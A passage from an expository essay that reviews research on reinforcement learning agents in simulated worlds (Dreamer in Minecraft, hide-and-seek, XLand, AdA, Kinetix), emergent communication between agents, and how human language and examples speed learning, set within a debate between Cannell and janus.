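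In between, the number of tries depends on how far apart the rewards are. If a reward comes after every $k$ steps, the agent needs about $(12/k) \times 100^k$ tries:

| Steps that earn a reward | Tries needed |
|---|---|
| Every step | 1,200 |
| Every second step | 60,000 |
| Every third step | 4 million |
| Only the last | $10^{24}$ |

These figures show how much a designer can shorten an agent's search by adding a few rewards in the right places. They are not estimates of Dreamer's training time, because the real steps are not equally hard and Dreamer does not search blindly.

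Dreamer also needs milestones because it heavily discounts distant rewards. Its training multiplies a reward by 0.997 for every step of delay. A reward 50 seconds away keeps about 5% of its value, and a diamond 20 minutes away keeps about $5 \times 10^{-32}$ of it. The diamond therefore has practically no influence on what Dreamer does at the start of a game. Dreamer collects wood because wood earns a point and soon leads to planks, which earn another.

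The list of milestones is a human abstraction, made by someone who already knew the route to a diamond. That person picked 12 items out of more than 400 and left out beds, boats and bread. Dreamer saw no human play, and the list contains no words for it to read, but the list shortens its search much as the sentence "stone needs a pickaxe" would.

The result is still not trivial, because the list includes a reward for planks but doesn't include instructions for making them, and the three weaker algorithms had the same list. An agent might also manage without the list if it were rewarded for every new kind of item, since Minecraft's recipes already force a player to make the tools in order. The designer of such a reward wouldn't need to know the steps to a diamond, but the agent would also earn points for hundreds of items unrelated to diamonds. This reward would still rely on the game's division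 of the world into named items.

### Whether Dreamer's skill transferred

The landscape changes from game to game, so Dreamer could not succeed by memorising a map. Danijar Hafner told Scientific American that a player has to understand what is in front of it. The agent learned to find trees, caves and ore in places it had never seen.

That is transfer between landscapes with the same recipes, physics and goal. Hafner and colleagues also used Dreamer on more than 150 tasks, including Atari games and simulated robots, without adjusting its settings for each one. This is impressive evidence that the learning algorithm is general. But they trained a separate agent for each task, so what the Minecraft agent learned did not help the agents that played Atari games. They named training a single world model across many domains as a goal for future research.

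### Hide-and-seek

Competing agents can break a hard problem into smaller ones for each other, much as a milestone list does. *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues at OpenAI, 2019) showed this with teams of one to three hiders and one to three seekers in a simulated arena with walls, boxes and ramps. The hiders earned a point for each moment when no seeker could see any of them and lost one otherwise, and the seekers earned the opposite. The hiders had some time to prepare before the seekers could move.

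Nobody rewarded the agents for touching the boxes or ramps. Over hundreds of millions of games, they went through six strategies:

1. Seekers chased hiders, who ran away.
2. After about 25 million games, hiders built shelters out of boxes and locked them in place.
3. After another 75 million, seekers pushed ramps against the shelters and climbed in.
4. Ten million games later, hiders dragged the ramps to the edge of the arena and locked them there.
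5. After 380 million games in total, seekers used a locked ramp to climb onto a box, then rode the box to the shelter.
6. Hiders locked all the boxes before building.

The researchers had expected the sequence to end with the locked ramps. Agents could ride boxes because of a quirk in the simulator, which let an agent move itself and the box it was holding even when its feet were off the ground.

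Each new strategy gave the other team a problem slightly harder than the last, so the agents had something like a list of milestones that no person had written. People still supplied a great deal, including movable boxes, ramps of a useful height and an action that locked things in place. The agents received the positions and sizes of visible objects directly, so they did not have to learn to see. Fewer strategies appeared when the researchers varied the arenas less. Some small rule changes, such as giving each agent its own lock instead of one for the team, greatly increased the training needed.

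Baker and colleagues also tried replacing competition with curiosity, which Cannell hoped could supply rewards in a simulated world. They rewarded agents for reaching situations the agents had rarely seen. The agents moved boxes a lot when the researchers counted only box positions as part of the situation, but far less when they counted everything the agents observed, presumably because almost any movement then produced something new. So to get the agents to move boxes much in this arena, the researchers had to choose which kind of novelty to reward.

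To test what the hide-and-seek agents had learned, Baker and colleagues trained them further on five new tasks with the same objects and controls. On three tasks, the agents learned faster and ended up slightly better than agents that started from scratch or from curiosity training. These were returning to a starting point after locking a box, locking boxes in a hidden order, and placing boxes on marked spots. The hide-and-seek agents did slightly worse than the curiosity-trained agents at keeping count of boxes that had gone behind a wall.

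The fifth task was to build a shelter around a cylinder. Agents that had spent millions of games building shelters learned this slightly more slowly than agents with random weights. The failure is striking because the objects were the same and the new task differed mainly in what the shelter was for. The researchers suspected that the skills were too closely tied to the rest of hide-and-seek for the agents to reuse them. They also acknowledged that their arena had little room for a seventh strategy.

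### XLand

One way to try to keep agents from learning only what a single game rewards is to train them on many games. DeepMind did this with XLand, a simulated 3D world with movable cubes, spheres, pyramids and slabs. *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues, 2021) describes how a program generates the landscapes and a simple formal language specifies the goals. A goal might be to hold a purple sphere while standing near a yellow one, or to see an opponent without being seen. The agent received the goal along with its view of the world, and earned a point for every moment the goal was met.

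Most random tasks were too easy or too hard to teach an agent anything. So before training on a task, the system ran it ten times with the current agent and ten times with one that acted at random. It kept the task only if the current agent reliably beat the random one but seldom did very well. Without this filter, performance in one test fell by about 65%. Language model developers now want a similar "smooth gradient" of difficulty from their environments.

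The researchers also trained five generations of agents, with each new generation starting by imitating the best agent from the previous one. The first two generations got a special reward for repeatedly reaching a goal and then undoing it, which encouraged them to interfere with things. In an early test with neither this reward nor the task filter, agents learned nothing meaningful.

After training on about 700,000 different games, the final agent could score at least some points in every test task that a person could have solved. It played capture the flag and hide-and-seek reasonably well, although neither was among its training games. In one test, the researchers put its target on a high platform and removed every ramp, which never happened in training. The agent threw objects around until a slab landed against the platform, then froze the slab in place and walked up it. It may have been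 searching for a ramp, or it may just have had a habit of moving objects around when nothing else worked. Either behavior is useful, and much more general than anything shown by the agents trained on hide-and-seek.

Stooke and colleagues also found that training the agent for 100 million more steps on a new task, which took about 30 minutes of computing, could greatly improve its score. Agents trained on the same task from scratch often failed completely. Skills transferred much better than in hide-and-seek, but the tests still took place in XLand, with the same physics, controls and kinds of object.

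### AdA

DeepMind's next agent, AdA, had to work out rules that it could not see. In *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space*, Bauer, Baumli and colleagues (2023) added rules to XLand for how objects change when they come close together. In one task, a yellow sphere and a black cube might turn into a purple cube. In another, the same pair might produce something useless. The researchers could hide some or all of these rules from the agent.

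AdA played each task several times in a row, in trials of 10 to 40 seconds. The world reset after each trial, but AdA kept its memory, so it could try a combination, see it fail, and avoid it next time. Its weights didn't change during a test. Training had in effect taught it a way of experimenting that it could apply immediately to a new task.

XLand now allowed more than $10^{40}$ tasks. The researchers drew a pool of 25 billion, from 50,000 landscapes and 500,000 games, and again picked out those at the edge of the agent's ability. On new tasks from the same generator, AdA improved with more trials in over 80% of cases. On 30 tasks that people had designed by hand, it improved about as quickly as human players did. (The players complained of lag, which may have lowered their scores.)

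AdA reached this speed only after training for 100 billion steps, which is more than a century of game time however one converts the steps. The human players had presumably never seen XLand's chemistry before, and drew on what they knew from elsewhere.

AdA failed a task called Spacer Tool, which people could solve, in which the player has to use one object to move another. The researchers pointed out that such situations are extremely rare in XLand. Showing AdA a demonstration at the start often helped, but human demonstrations could not make up for what its training tasks had left out. Similarly, an agent trained with up to six trials per task stopped improving after 13 trials, and training with up to 24 largely fixed this.

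Bauer and colleagues said they had not used Minecraft because researchers cannot control all of its simulation, which makes it harder to create tasks that differ by small steps. On this view, XLand's adjustable rules are more useful than Minecraft's size, although a human player would probably find XLand much duller.

### Faster and broader worlds

Later researchers have made such training much faster by running the whole simulation on graphics processors. Craftax, which Matthews, Beukman and colleagues introduced in 2024, includes a fast version of Crafter, a two-dimensional game modelled on Minecraft. A standard algorithm could play a billion steps of it in under an hour on one graphics processor and earn about 90% of the possible reward. The researchers then added dungeons, magic and harder enemies. In this harder game, existing methods made little progress in a billion steps, including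 methods designed to encourage exploration.

The same group's *Kinetix* (2024) is one of the broadest demonstrations of transfer by an agent trained from scratch. The researchers generated tens of millions of small two-dimensional physics puzzles out of shapes, joints, motors and thrusters. The goal in every puzzle is to make a green shape touch a blue one without letting it touch a red one. Puzzles of this form can represent walking robots, grasping arms and simple video games. The trained agent solved some human-designed puzzles it had never seen. After further training on individual puzzles, it did much better than an agent without the earlier training, and it solved a few that the other agent never solved.

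JaxLife (Lu, Beukman and colleagues, 2024) is closer to Cannell's comparison with evolution. Its agents evolve by mutation and selection in a world where they have to survive and can program robots. They developed rudimentary tool use, farming and signalling. The robots were included in the hope that agents would build up a technology, but what evolved was still very simple.

People supply less detail in these worlds than they did with Dreamer's milestones, but they still choose what the worlds can contain. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) includes a short program for generating dungeon levels. It draws two rivers of lava, water or ice, places two monsters at random, turns 5% of the floor into trees and adds a staircase. Such a program can produce endless levels without anyone designing each one, but no level will contain a bridge or a shopkeeper unless someone adds them to the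 program.

### Small budgets or local skills

These agents learned a lot, but none became generally intelligent. One possible explanation is that their worlds were too small and they had too little compute. Larger versions of Dreamer scored higher and needed less play. AdA improved with a larger network, a longer memory and more training tasks, though enlarging the network helped less when the training worlds were too simple. The largest version of AdA had just over 500 million parameters, compared with 175 billion for GPT-3. If this explanation is right, a bigger agent in a more varied world should develop much wider abilities.

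The other reading is that such worlds reward only local skill, as the hard-paths hypothesis would predict. The hide-and-seek agents built shelters for millions of games without learning a reusable shelter-building skill. AdA could experiment with new combinations of objects but could not learn an unfamiliar use of a tool. On this view, a larger budget would produce an agent that is very good at XLand but still of little use elsewhere.

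Better scores in the training world can't settle this, since we would expect them under both readings. The computer scientist Jeff Clune suggested to Scientific American that the next big target is killing the Ender Dragon, Minecraft's most fearsome monster. That would take remarkable exploration and planning, but an agent could do it and still know nothing that applies outside Minecraft.

A better test would move agents to a world with different physics, objects and controls, and measure how much training their earlier experience saves. If an agent with random weights needs $N_0$ steps to learn a new task and the experienced agent needs $N_1$, the saving is

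$$G = \frac{N_0}{N_1}$$

An agent that needs 10 million steps instead of 100 million has $G = 10$. If nothing carries over, $G$ is 1. It can also be lower, as it was for the hide-and-seek agents that had to build a shelter. Researchers would then repeat the test with agents from larger and more varied training worlds. If $G$ kept rising in the unfamiliar world, the earlier experiments were probably too small. If it stayed near 1 while scores in the training world climbed, the agents had learned skills specific to the training world.

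The test should include agents that had the same amount of training in a dull world, because any long training might improve how a network uses its memory, as training on automata did for language models. Researchers should also choose the new world before training begins. DeepMind could probably fix AdA's failure on Spacer Tool by adding thousands of tool puzzles to XLand, but this would mostly show that its designers knew what was missing. It would also help to include specialists trained only on the target task, as *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* does with laser tag levels and Formula 1 tracks, because needing much less training means little if both agents end up playing badly.

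Until someone runs a test like this at scale, the results seem to fit a middle position best. Agents have transferred their skills about as widely as their training tasks varied. They transferred hardly anything from one game of hide-and-seek, but did quite well across XLand or Kinetix. Minecraft with a single goal is closer to hide-and-seek in task variety, despite its enormous landscapes. Researchers would have to vary the goals and rules as well as the terrain for agents to learn much more from it. They do not yet know how far an agent's abilities would then extend beyond the variations they had thought of.

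## Whether agents can acquire language inside a simulated world

In the November 2022 exchange, janus said that nobody yet knew how to make agents raised in a simulation learn a language from scratch, and that a brute-force search, such as one using evolutionary algorithms, would take much more computing power. This puzzled Cannell, who thought it obvious that a sufficiently powerful learner would pick up language if adults talked to it and to each other, as they do around a child. He guessed that this would take ten years of data, perhaps from a thousand volunteers giving a couple of weeks each. He thought nobody had done it partly because nobody had bothered, and perhaps also because existing systems learned too slowly.

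They seem to have had different tasks in mind. Agents with nobody to learn from must invent a language, and brute-force search might be the only way to do that. An agent surrounded by people who already speak a language only has to learn it.

### Two objects and two signals

The philosopher David Lewis described a very simple case of invention in 1969. In his signalling game, a sender knows something that a receiver needs to know, and the signals have no meaning at the start. Bernard (2023) divides each round into four steps:

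1. The game selects a state of the world, which only the sender can see.
2. The sender produces a signal.
3. The receiver sees the signal and chooses an action.
4. Both find out whether the action was correct.

Suppose the sender sees either coal or iron, with equal probability, and can send only A or B. The receiver then guesses which it was. The sender uses signal A with probability $x$ for coal and $y$ for iron. The receiver guesses coal with probability $u$ after A and $v$ after B. Their chance of success is

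$$P = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2}(x - y)(u - v)$$

If all four probabilities start at one half, the agents succeed half the time. The formula also shows the chicken-and-egg problem that Byrnes described. The sender gains nothing by distinguishing coal from iron while $u$ equals $v$, and the receiver gains nothing by listening while $x$ equals $y$.

Luck can break the deadlock if the sender happens to send A when it sees coal and the receiver happens to guess coal. The reward makes both choices slightly more likely. After a few such rounds, $x$ and $u$ might be 0.55, and $y$ and $v$ might be 0.45. The agents now succeed 50.5% of the time, which gives both a small incentive to continue in the same direction. At 0.9 and 0.1 they succeed 82% of the time, and at 1 and 0 they always succeed. If their early luck had involved B instead, they would have reached the opposite code, which works equally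 well.

Agents can therefore easily invent two words when a researcher gives them the objects, the signals and a shared reward. Most research on emergent communication (codes that agents develop among themselves) uses larger versions of this game.

### Codes that work but are unlike human language

Human language is compositional, so people can work out what "red square" means from "red" and "square". Kottur, Moura and colleagues (2017), in *Natural Language Does Not Emerge 'Naturally' in Multi-Agent Dialog*, tested whether a code invented by agents would also be compositional. One agent saw an object that had one of four colours, one of four shapes and one of four styles. A second agent had to find out two of these three attributes by exchanging symbols with the first over two rounds.

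The agents always learned to solve the task for the objects they trained on, but their method depended on the limits placed on their vocabulary and memory. When each had 64 symbols, the answering agent mostly ignored the questions and used pairs of symbols as code names for whole objects. The agents had no agreed code names for new objects, and got both attributes right for only 25.6% of them. With 3 symbols for questions and 12 for answers, this rose to 38.5%. It reached 74.4% when the researchers cut the answers to 4 symbols and erased the answering agent's memory between rounds. Each symbol then had a consistent meaning. For example, one symbol always meant blue when it answered a question about colour.

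Erasing an agent's memory is an awkward requirement if the goal is general intelligence. It may also be unnecessary when there are more objects to describe. Kottur and colleagues used only 64, few enough for agents to name one by one. *Compositionality and Generalization in Emergent Languages* (Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues, 2020) used objects with two to four attributes and up to 100 values for each. When there were enough possible objects, the agents could describe new combinations of these values almost perfectly.

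Yet many of the successful codes were hardly compositional. How compositional a code was correlated significantly with how well it handled new objects in only 4 of 141 settings. So the need to describe new things is apparently not enough to make agents' language resemble ours. But new agents learned compositional codes more easily, even if their networks had a different design. Compositional structure, once it appeared, might therefore persist in a code that many new agents had to learn.

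Invented codes can also be inefficient. People tend to use short words for common things. In *Anti-efficient encoding in emergent communication* (2019), Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues gave a speaker 1,000 possible inputs, the most common of which came up 1,000 times as often as the rarest. The agents used their longest messages for the most common inputs. Long messages were easier for the listener to tell apart, and the speaker had no reason to keep messages short. When the researchers added a penalty for long messages, the code began to follow the human pattern. People don't need such a penalty because speaking already takes effort.

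### Larger groups and a shared code

Because small experiments might be a poor guide, Chaabouni, Strub and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Communication at Scale*, increased the amount of data, the difficulty of the task and the number of agents (up to 100). In experiments with people, larger groups tend to invent more systematic languages, but larger groups of networks did not develop more compositional ones. *On the role of population heterogeneity in emergent communication* (2022) proposed that the simulated agents had been too similar. Making some learn faster than others partly reproduced the effect of group size seen in people.

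Agents' roles also affect whether they develop a shared language. In many experiments, some agents only speak and others only listen. In *Cultural Evolution Drives the Emergence of Conventions in Neural Emergent Communication*, Toquebiau, Botoko Ekila and colleagues (2026) let every agent do both, and also trained listeners to imitate the speaker's choice of symbol. In a test with photographs, ten such agents succeeded in over 99% of games, and two of them chose the same symbol for the same scene 94% of the time. When roles were fixed, speakers agreed less than 2% of the time, but the agents still succeeded in 98% of games because the listeners had learned a separate code for each speaker.

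Agents still shared codes in groups of 1,000, and these groups succeeded 96% of the time. Shared codes were also easier to learn. A newcomer needed fewer than 5,000 games on average to understand agents with the most uniform codes, compared with 10,000 when codes had developed without imitation. These results make a common vocabulary seem much easier to explain, but the messages couldn't have grammar because each was a single symbol from a fixed list of 100. In games with pictures of faces, one symbol went with a mixture of smiling, youth and blond hair, and another with grey-haired men.

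### How close the invented languages come

Boldt and Mortensen (2025), in *Searching for the Most Human-like Emergent Language*, indirectly measured how closely invented languages resemble human language. They trained a small language model on 15 million symbols of an invented language, then on a smaller amount of text in a human language, and measured how well it predicted that text. The model should predict the text better if the invented language is more human-like. They ran well over 1,000 versions of a simple signalling game to find the best settings.

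Their best codes did better than any earlier emergent language they tested. The codes also beat a sample of Hindi, but that sample had unusually low entropy and did much worse than the other human languages. They were far behind French, Arabic and Mandarin. The codes used about 1,000 different words, whereas most earlier codes in a survey by the same researchers had 70 or fewer. Their word frequencies did not follow the pattern typical of human languages, in which a few words are very common and most are rare.

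This is real progress, but the measure is statistical and is weak evidence of what a language can express. The agents' messages described only lists of attribute values. The researchers also used human language to guide the search, choosing settings that helped a model learn Danish.

Levy, Paradise and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Translation of Emergent Communication*, tried to translate such codes into English. Their agents picked out photographs using messages of six symbols. The researchers gave a translation system these messages and a separate set of English captions, without indicating which caption went with which message. The translations usually named the main objects in a photograph but missed finer details. Their fluency isn't evidence about the agents' messages, because the system had already learned English and how people describe photographs. But on a 100-point measure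 of overlap with human captions, the system scored 6 to 9 for the agents' codes and less than 0.1 for a random baseline, so some of the translations' meaning clearly came from the messages. The researchers also found that each run of the game produced a different code.

These agents can agree on labels for things in front of them, but such labels fall far short of a language in which they could explain a plan, ask why something failed or discuss an object nobody has seen. The usual games do not reward any of this, because the only task is to identify the right object or its attributes. janus described the invention of language as an unsolved problem, and that still seems right.

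### Nicaraguan Sign Language

People have invented a full language without one to copy. Before the late 1970s, most deaf Nicaraguans had little contact with each other and communicated with their families through homemade gestures. In 1977 a new special education centre in Managua brought together about 50 deaf children. A vocational school opened in 1980, and by 1983 the two schools had over 400 deaf pupils. Teachers tried with little success to teach them spoken Spanish and lip-reading. On the playground and the school buses, the children combined their gestures into a shared system, and younger children who joined them later turned it into a richer language.

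Senghas, Kita and Özyürek (2004), in *Children Creating Core Properties of Language*, documented part of this change. They asked deaf signers to describe a cartoon in which a cat rolls down a steep street. Hearing Nicaraguans who gestured while speaking showed the rolling and the descent in one movement, and signers from the first group of pupils mostly did the same. Those who entered the community later more often made one sign for rolling and then another for going down. Signers can combine separate signs in new ways, which is how compositional language works. The youngest learners had made the language more systematic than the version they saw, much as the findings on newcomers in simulated groups would suggest.

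Cannell could take some encouragement from this, because a few hundred children needed only a decade or so. But the children had many advantages that a network with random weights lacks. They inherited their brains from a long line of language users. Before they met, they had spent years watching the world and had learned about objects, people and events. They could follow someone's gaze, guess what that person wanted and copy what they did, and they badly wanted to communicate. Most had already used gestures at home. They also lived among hearing people in a society full of human concepts, though they could not hear its language.

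The evidence fits janus's argument about computing power quite well, because a new language appeared quickly, but only among learners whom evolution had already equipped to create one.

### Learning from people in a simulated room

DeepMind has tried something closer to Cannell's proposal. In *Imitating Interactive Intelligence* (2020), its Interactive Agents Team recorded pairs of people playing language games in the Playroom, a simulated room of toys and furniture. One person made a request or asked a question, and the other responded. The team then trained agents largely by imitation of these recordings. The agents learned to interpret instructions and to produce language of their own.

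This is much closer to ordinary language than a signalling code, but the agents did not learn from scratch because they had human demonstrations to copy. The team argued that copying would not be enough to make agents broadly capable, and that they would have to interact with people and learn from them directly.

*Creating Multimodal Interactive Agents with Imitation and Self-Supervised Learning* (2021), which moved the work to a simulated house with several rooms, explains why imitation might still have to come first. People are more willing to keep interacting with an agent that shows rudimentary intelligence. This problem would be most severe for Cannell's volunteers, because an agent with random weights would show no sign of understanding for a long time. It is hard to imagine a thousand strangers tolerating this the way parents do with babies.

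An agent can also learn language without a teacher or a demonstration if the words help it get a reward. In *Simple Embodied Language Learning as a Byproduct of Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Liu, Suri and colleagues built simulated office buildings in which an agent had to find a particular office. Its location differed in each building, and a floor plan on the wall gave a short written description of where it was. The agent saw the floor plan only as an image and got no reward for reading it. It still learned to visit the floor plan, read it and go to the right office, even with layouts and phrases it had not seen in training.

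The result depends on how the researchers varied the buildings. If the office had always been in the same place, the agent could have memorised the route and ignored the writing. The language was also very simple, and researchers had put it where it would be useful. Within those limits, the result is good evidence that a world can make pre-built abstractions worth learning, and that an agent can then learn them through reinforcement learning. In Minecraft, signs showing where to dig might also make language worth learning, provided the right place to dig changed from one world to the next.

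### A child-sized quantity of text

Even a group of volunteers can produce only a limited amount of language. The BabyLM Challenge, which began in 2023, tests how much a model can learn from an amount of language closer to what a child hears. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs* (2026) describes its two main divisions, which limit models to training on fewer than 10 million or fewer than 100 million words. A child has probably heard no more than 100 million words by age 13.

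The challenge puts a lot of weight on grammar. For example, a model might have to give a higher probability to "the cats near the door are asleep" than to the same sentence with "is". The organisers of the 2023 round reported that the winning design scored higher on their tests than models trained on trillions of words. A network therefore seems able to learn much of English grammar from about as many words as a child encounters.

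The network did not necessarily learn as a child does. The rules described in *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (2026) let models go through the text ten times and set no limit on computing power. Unlike a child, the 2025 winner on language tasks in the smaller division learned by filling in hidden words, and the choice of which words to hide changed during training. Only 39% of the original training collections was meant to resemble what children hear, and more such material would not necessarily help. *BabyBabelLM* (2025) cites a finding that training on speech addressed to children did not consistently improve grammar in English, French or German.

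Conversation, which is central to Cannell's plan, has been harder to use. *Dialogue Is Not Enough to Make a Communicative BabyLM* (2025) reports that neither dialogue nor reinforcement learning inspired by child development was enough. The BabyLM challenge has also had a division in which a small model learns by interacting with a larger one. This is useful for studying feedback, but the larger model has already learned from far more text than any child hears. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Gul, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) announced a fourth round with a new division for English, Dutch and Chinese, which should help show whether the earlier results apply only to English.

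BabyLM weakens one possible objection to Cannell, that ten years of conversation would contain too few words to learn a language from. But most of its models are trained only on text, which is already divided into words. An agent in a simulated world would have to pick the words out of sound and connect them with what it saw and did.

### Ten years of Minecraft

Cannell's two guesses fit together well, since a thousand volunteers each working two 40-hour weeks would supply 80,000 hours, close to the 87,600 hours in ten years. The nearest existing collection is probably the one in *PLAICraft* (He, Weilbach and colleagues, 2025), recorded on a Minecraft server where people play together and talk through microphones. It includes what each player sees, hears, says and does with the keyboard and mouse, aligned to the millisecond. Voices get quieter with distance, and buildings stay where players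 leave them, so the recordings contain a good deal of what a child in such a world would experience.

He and colleagues collected about 13,300 hours from 18,117 people and released 5,525 hours from 232 of them. The table compares this with ten years around the clock and with the waking hours of a child who is awake 14 hours a day.

| Recordings | Hours | Share of ten years | Share of ten years' waking hours |
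|---|---|---|---|
| Collected | 13,300 | 15% | 26% |
| Released | 5,525 | 6% | 11% |

A university group has gathered a noticeable fraction of what Cannell asked for, mostly from volunteers who came to play a free game. The group found it harder to keep players than to recruit them. The median participant played for about four minutes, though the 232 people in the released recordings averaged about 24 hours each.

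The recordings also contain less language than their length suggests. Players often work alone, and when two of them talk, the same conversation appears in both recordings. Nonstop speech at 150 words a minute would produce about 50 million words over the released hours. If people spoke for a tenth of that time, the total would be 5 million, half the limit for BabyLM's smaller division.

Researchers have so far done little language-related training on the recordings. Yoo and colleagues used 50 hours from one player, known as Alex, to train a model that generates the next frames of video. The model learned from the video in order, somewhat as a person would, but it does not talk or play. For future agents, He and colleagues wrote test questions such as "What do you have in your right hand?", with the correct answer "Carrot". The existing Minecraft agents they considered could not reliably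 press a key on request, and none could speak.

A bigger collection of recordings would not fully test Cannell's idea, because the people in them talk to each other and never to the learner. An agent trained on them can't point at a block and ask its name, or find out from someone's reaction that it used the wrong word. To test the idea fully, researchers would have to put a learning agent on the server and persuade people to talk to it for years, beginning long before it could answer.

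## How much human language and human examples add

An agent that learned a language in a simulated world might not benefit from it. Researchers can measure the benefit by keeping a task the same and changing only what the learner gets from other people. Most of these experiments are small, but they are much better controlled than a comparison between language models and Minecraft agents, which differ in almost every way.

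### Familiar things and written advice

People bring a lot of knowledge to a game they have never played. In *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games* (2018), Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues measured the value of this knowledge by redrawing a simple game in several ways without changing its layout. The player had to avoid spikes and monsters, climb ladders, fetch a key and take it to a door, without instructions. The researchers had 120 new players try each version.

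| Version | Average minutes | Average deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| Plain blocks instead of pictures of objects | 4.3 | 11.1 |
| Misleading pictures, such as ice cream instead of spikes | 6.1 | 13.7 |
| Platforms and ladders that all look different and blend into the background | 7.6 | 14.8 |
| Plain blocks hidden among decoy blocks | 7.7 | 20.2 |
| All visual cues about objects hidden | 20 | 40 |

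In the original game, nearly every player went to the key before the door. When plain blocks replaced the pictures, only 42 of the 120 players did. The idea that keys open doors comes from human culture, and players took 2.4 times as long when the game hid this and similar ideas. Hiding which things were objects slowed them down even more. Babies seem to have a rough sense of objects by two months, long before they know any words, so much of what helped these players probably didn't come from language.

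Dubey and colleagues also trained a curiosity-driven agent from random weights, using a smaller game because the full one was too hard for it. People finished the small game in about 3,000 actions, or 6,500 after the researchers removed familiar textures. The agent needed about 4 million either way, so even without the textures it took about 600 times as many actions as people did. People still knew about gravity and arrow keys, and they presumably expected the game to have a goal.

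Familiar ideas can also hurt performance. In another small game, 30 people saw a princess, assumed she was the goal and went straight to her, which ended the game. An agent that moved at random collected almost four times as much reward because it found prizes hidden in the empty space.

*Language and Experience* (Colas, Mills and colleagues, 2025) tested the value of words more directly. Participants played ten games made of coloured squares and had to discover the rules. Some relied only on their own experience, while others also read advice from an earlier player. Advice reduced the median number of attempts from 4 to 2.25. It helped most when the rules were obscure or there were many dangers, and least when players mainly needed quick reactions. About one message in nine contained a mistake. One player, warned about harmless green squares, avoided them completely for the first three attempts.

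Colas and colleagues also built a program that learns from experience and advice together. It keeps 20 candidate theories of the game's rules and updates their probabilities using Bayes' rule:

$$P(T \mid E, L) \propto P(E \mid T)\,P(L \mid T)\,P(T)$$

Here $T$ is a theory, $E$ is what the program has experienced and $L$ is the advice. A language model estimates $P(L \mid T)$, the probability that someone who believed the theory would write that advice. Suppose two theories start out equally likely, and the message "avoid yellow" is nine times as probable under the theory that yellow squares kill as under the other. After reading the message, the program gives that theory a probability of 90%.

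Human advice cut the program's median number of attempts from 2.5 to 1.25. In another test, ten copies of the program played one after another with only two lives each, and each wrote advice for the next. Later copies did better than the first in every game that the first had not already mastered, although they sometimes slipped back in two games. This is a small version of the ratchet that Tomasello described in human culture.

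However, the program is a poor model of an agent that starts from scratch, because it had a language model to read the advice and wrote its theories in the same formal vocabulary that the designers used to build the games. An ordinary reinforcement learning agent did not solve any levels in ten lives.

### Explanations and descriptions

Agents can benefit from language even if they know none at the start. In *Tell me why! Explanations support learning relational and causal structure*, Lampinen, Roy and colleagues (2021) put agents in rooms with four objects and rewarded them for choosing the odd one out. One object might be the only green one, while shapes and textures came in pairs, so an agent had to compare all four. The researchers also trained some agents to predict short explanations of why a choice was right or wrong, then tested all the agents without explanations.

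Agents that had learned to predict explanations succeeded over 90% of the time, while agents that had not stayed near chance in the three-dimensional version. Irrelevant explanations gave no benefit, and relevant ones did not help agents that received them as input but did not have to predict them. Training agents to reconstruct the whole picture was not enough either, although a picture contains far more information than a sentence.

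In a second experiment, the right object during training was always unique in colour, shape and texture. The researchers tested the agents in rooms where one object had a unique colour, another a unique shape and a third a unique texture. Agents trained without explanations tended to choose by colour. Agents whose explanations had mentioned only shape, or only texture, chose by that property more than 85% of the time. The rewards were the same for all the agents, so the explanations determined which concept they learned from their experience.

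Explanations also helped agents learn to experiment. Agents had a magic wand that could change an object's colour, shape or texture, and three trials to find out which property earned a reward. A fourth trial was worth ten times as much. Only agents that predicted explanations learned to use the early trials to prepare for the last one.

The results are striking, but the program that wrote the explanations already had information about which property mattered, so its explanations nearly gave the agents the answer. Lampinen and colleagues think that other signals pointing to the same features could probably work as well, and that agents could learn most of the tasks from rewards alone with enough data.

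*Using natural language and program abstractions to instill human inductive biases* (Kumar, Correa and colleagues, 2022) compared human words with other descriptions. The agents uncovered tiles on a four-by-four board, trying to find all the red ones while revealing as few white ones as possible. People had created the boards by repeatedly guessing the colour of a hidden tile, assuming that a very simple rule had generated the board. As a control, the researchers trained a small neural network on the statistics of these boards and used it to generate similar ones.

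People did better on the human boards than on the machine-made ones. An ordinary agent did better on the machine-made boards, even though it had trained only on human ones. The researchers then made agents predict a numerical summary of a description of each board as they played. When people had written the descriptions, the agents got better at human boards and worse at machine-made ones, which made their strengths more like people's. Descriptions from a template that listed the row and column of every red tile improved performance on both kinds of board but did not produce this pattern.

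Kumar and colleagues then replaced the descriptions with short computer programs that drew the boards. When the system that wrote these programs could save and reuse useful pieces, agents trained with its programs also showed the human pattern. When it had only the basic drawing commands, the agents' performance did not differ significantly between the two kinds of board. A reusable piece of program can capture the same idea as a phrase such as "U shape", which replaces a list of tiles with a single concept. The abstraction therefore seems to be what matters, and a system can sometimes find one by searching for short descriptions. People still supplied the boards and the basic commands.

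### Language as a guide to exploration

In a world with few rewards, researchers often add a bonus for novelty, so that the agent tries to maximise the sum of

$$r_t + \beta\,b_t$$

where $r_t$ is the ordinary reward, $b_t$ is larger in less familiar situations and $\beta$ sets the importance of novelty. As in the hide-and-seek arena, researchers have to decide what counts as new. In a three-dimensional room, an agent gets a new picture every time it turns its head. If it visits 100 places and looks in 36 directions from each, it can see 3,600 views of a room containing only a bed and a key. The caption "you see a bed" might cover a thousand of these, so an agent rewarded for new captions would soon have to do something else, such as pick up the key.

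Tam, Roy and colleagues (2022), in *Semantic Exploration from Language Abstractions and Pretrained Representations*, tested this idea in DeepMind's Playroom and a simulated city. They calculated the bonus with networks trained on captioned photographs. The agents started from random weights and never received the networks' output. With this bonus, agents learned to lift, place and find objects 18% to 70% more efficiently, depending on the task and network. In the city, they explored about twice as much ground.

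Tam and colleagues also ran a control with mismatched captions, which came up about as often as the real ones but grouped scenes by arbitrary visual features. An agent guided by these captions learned to lift objects faster than one rewarded for seeing new images, but it failed at the harder tasks of placing and finding them. Having fewer categories therefore helped a little, but the agent needed sensible ones to do much better.

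*Improving Intrinsic Exploration with Language Abstractions* (Mu, Zhong and colleagues, 2022) used 13 tasks in two-dimensional games that describe events in short messages. Adding these messages to two existing exploration methods improved their overall performance by 47% and 85%. Most messages were not useful for the task. In one set of games, an agent needed only about 6 to 12 of the 652 possible messages, and simply rewarding it for every message failed.

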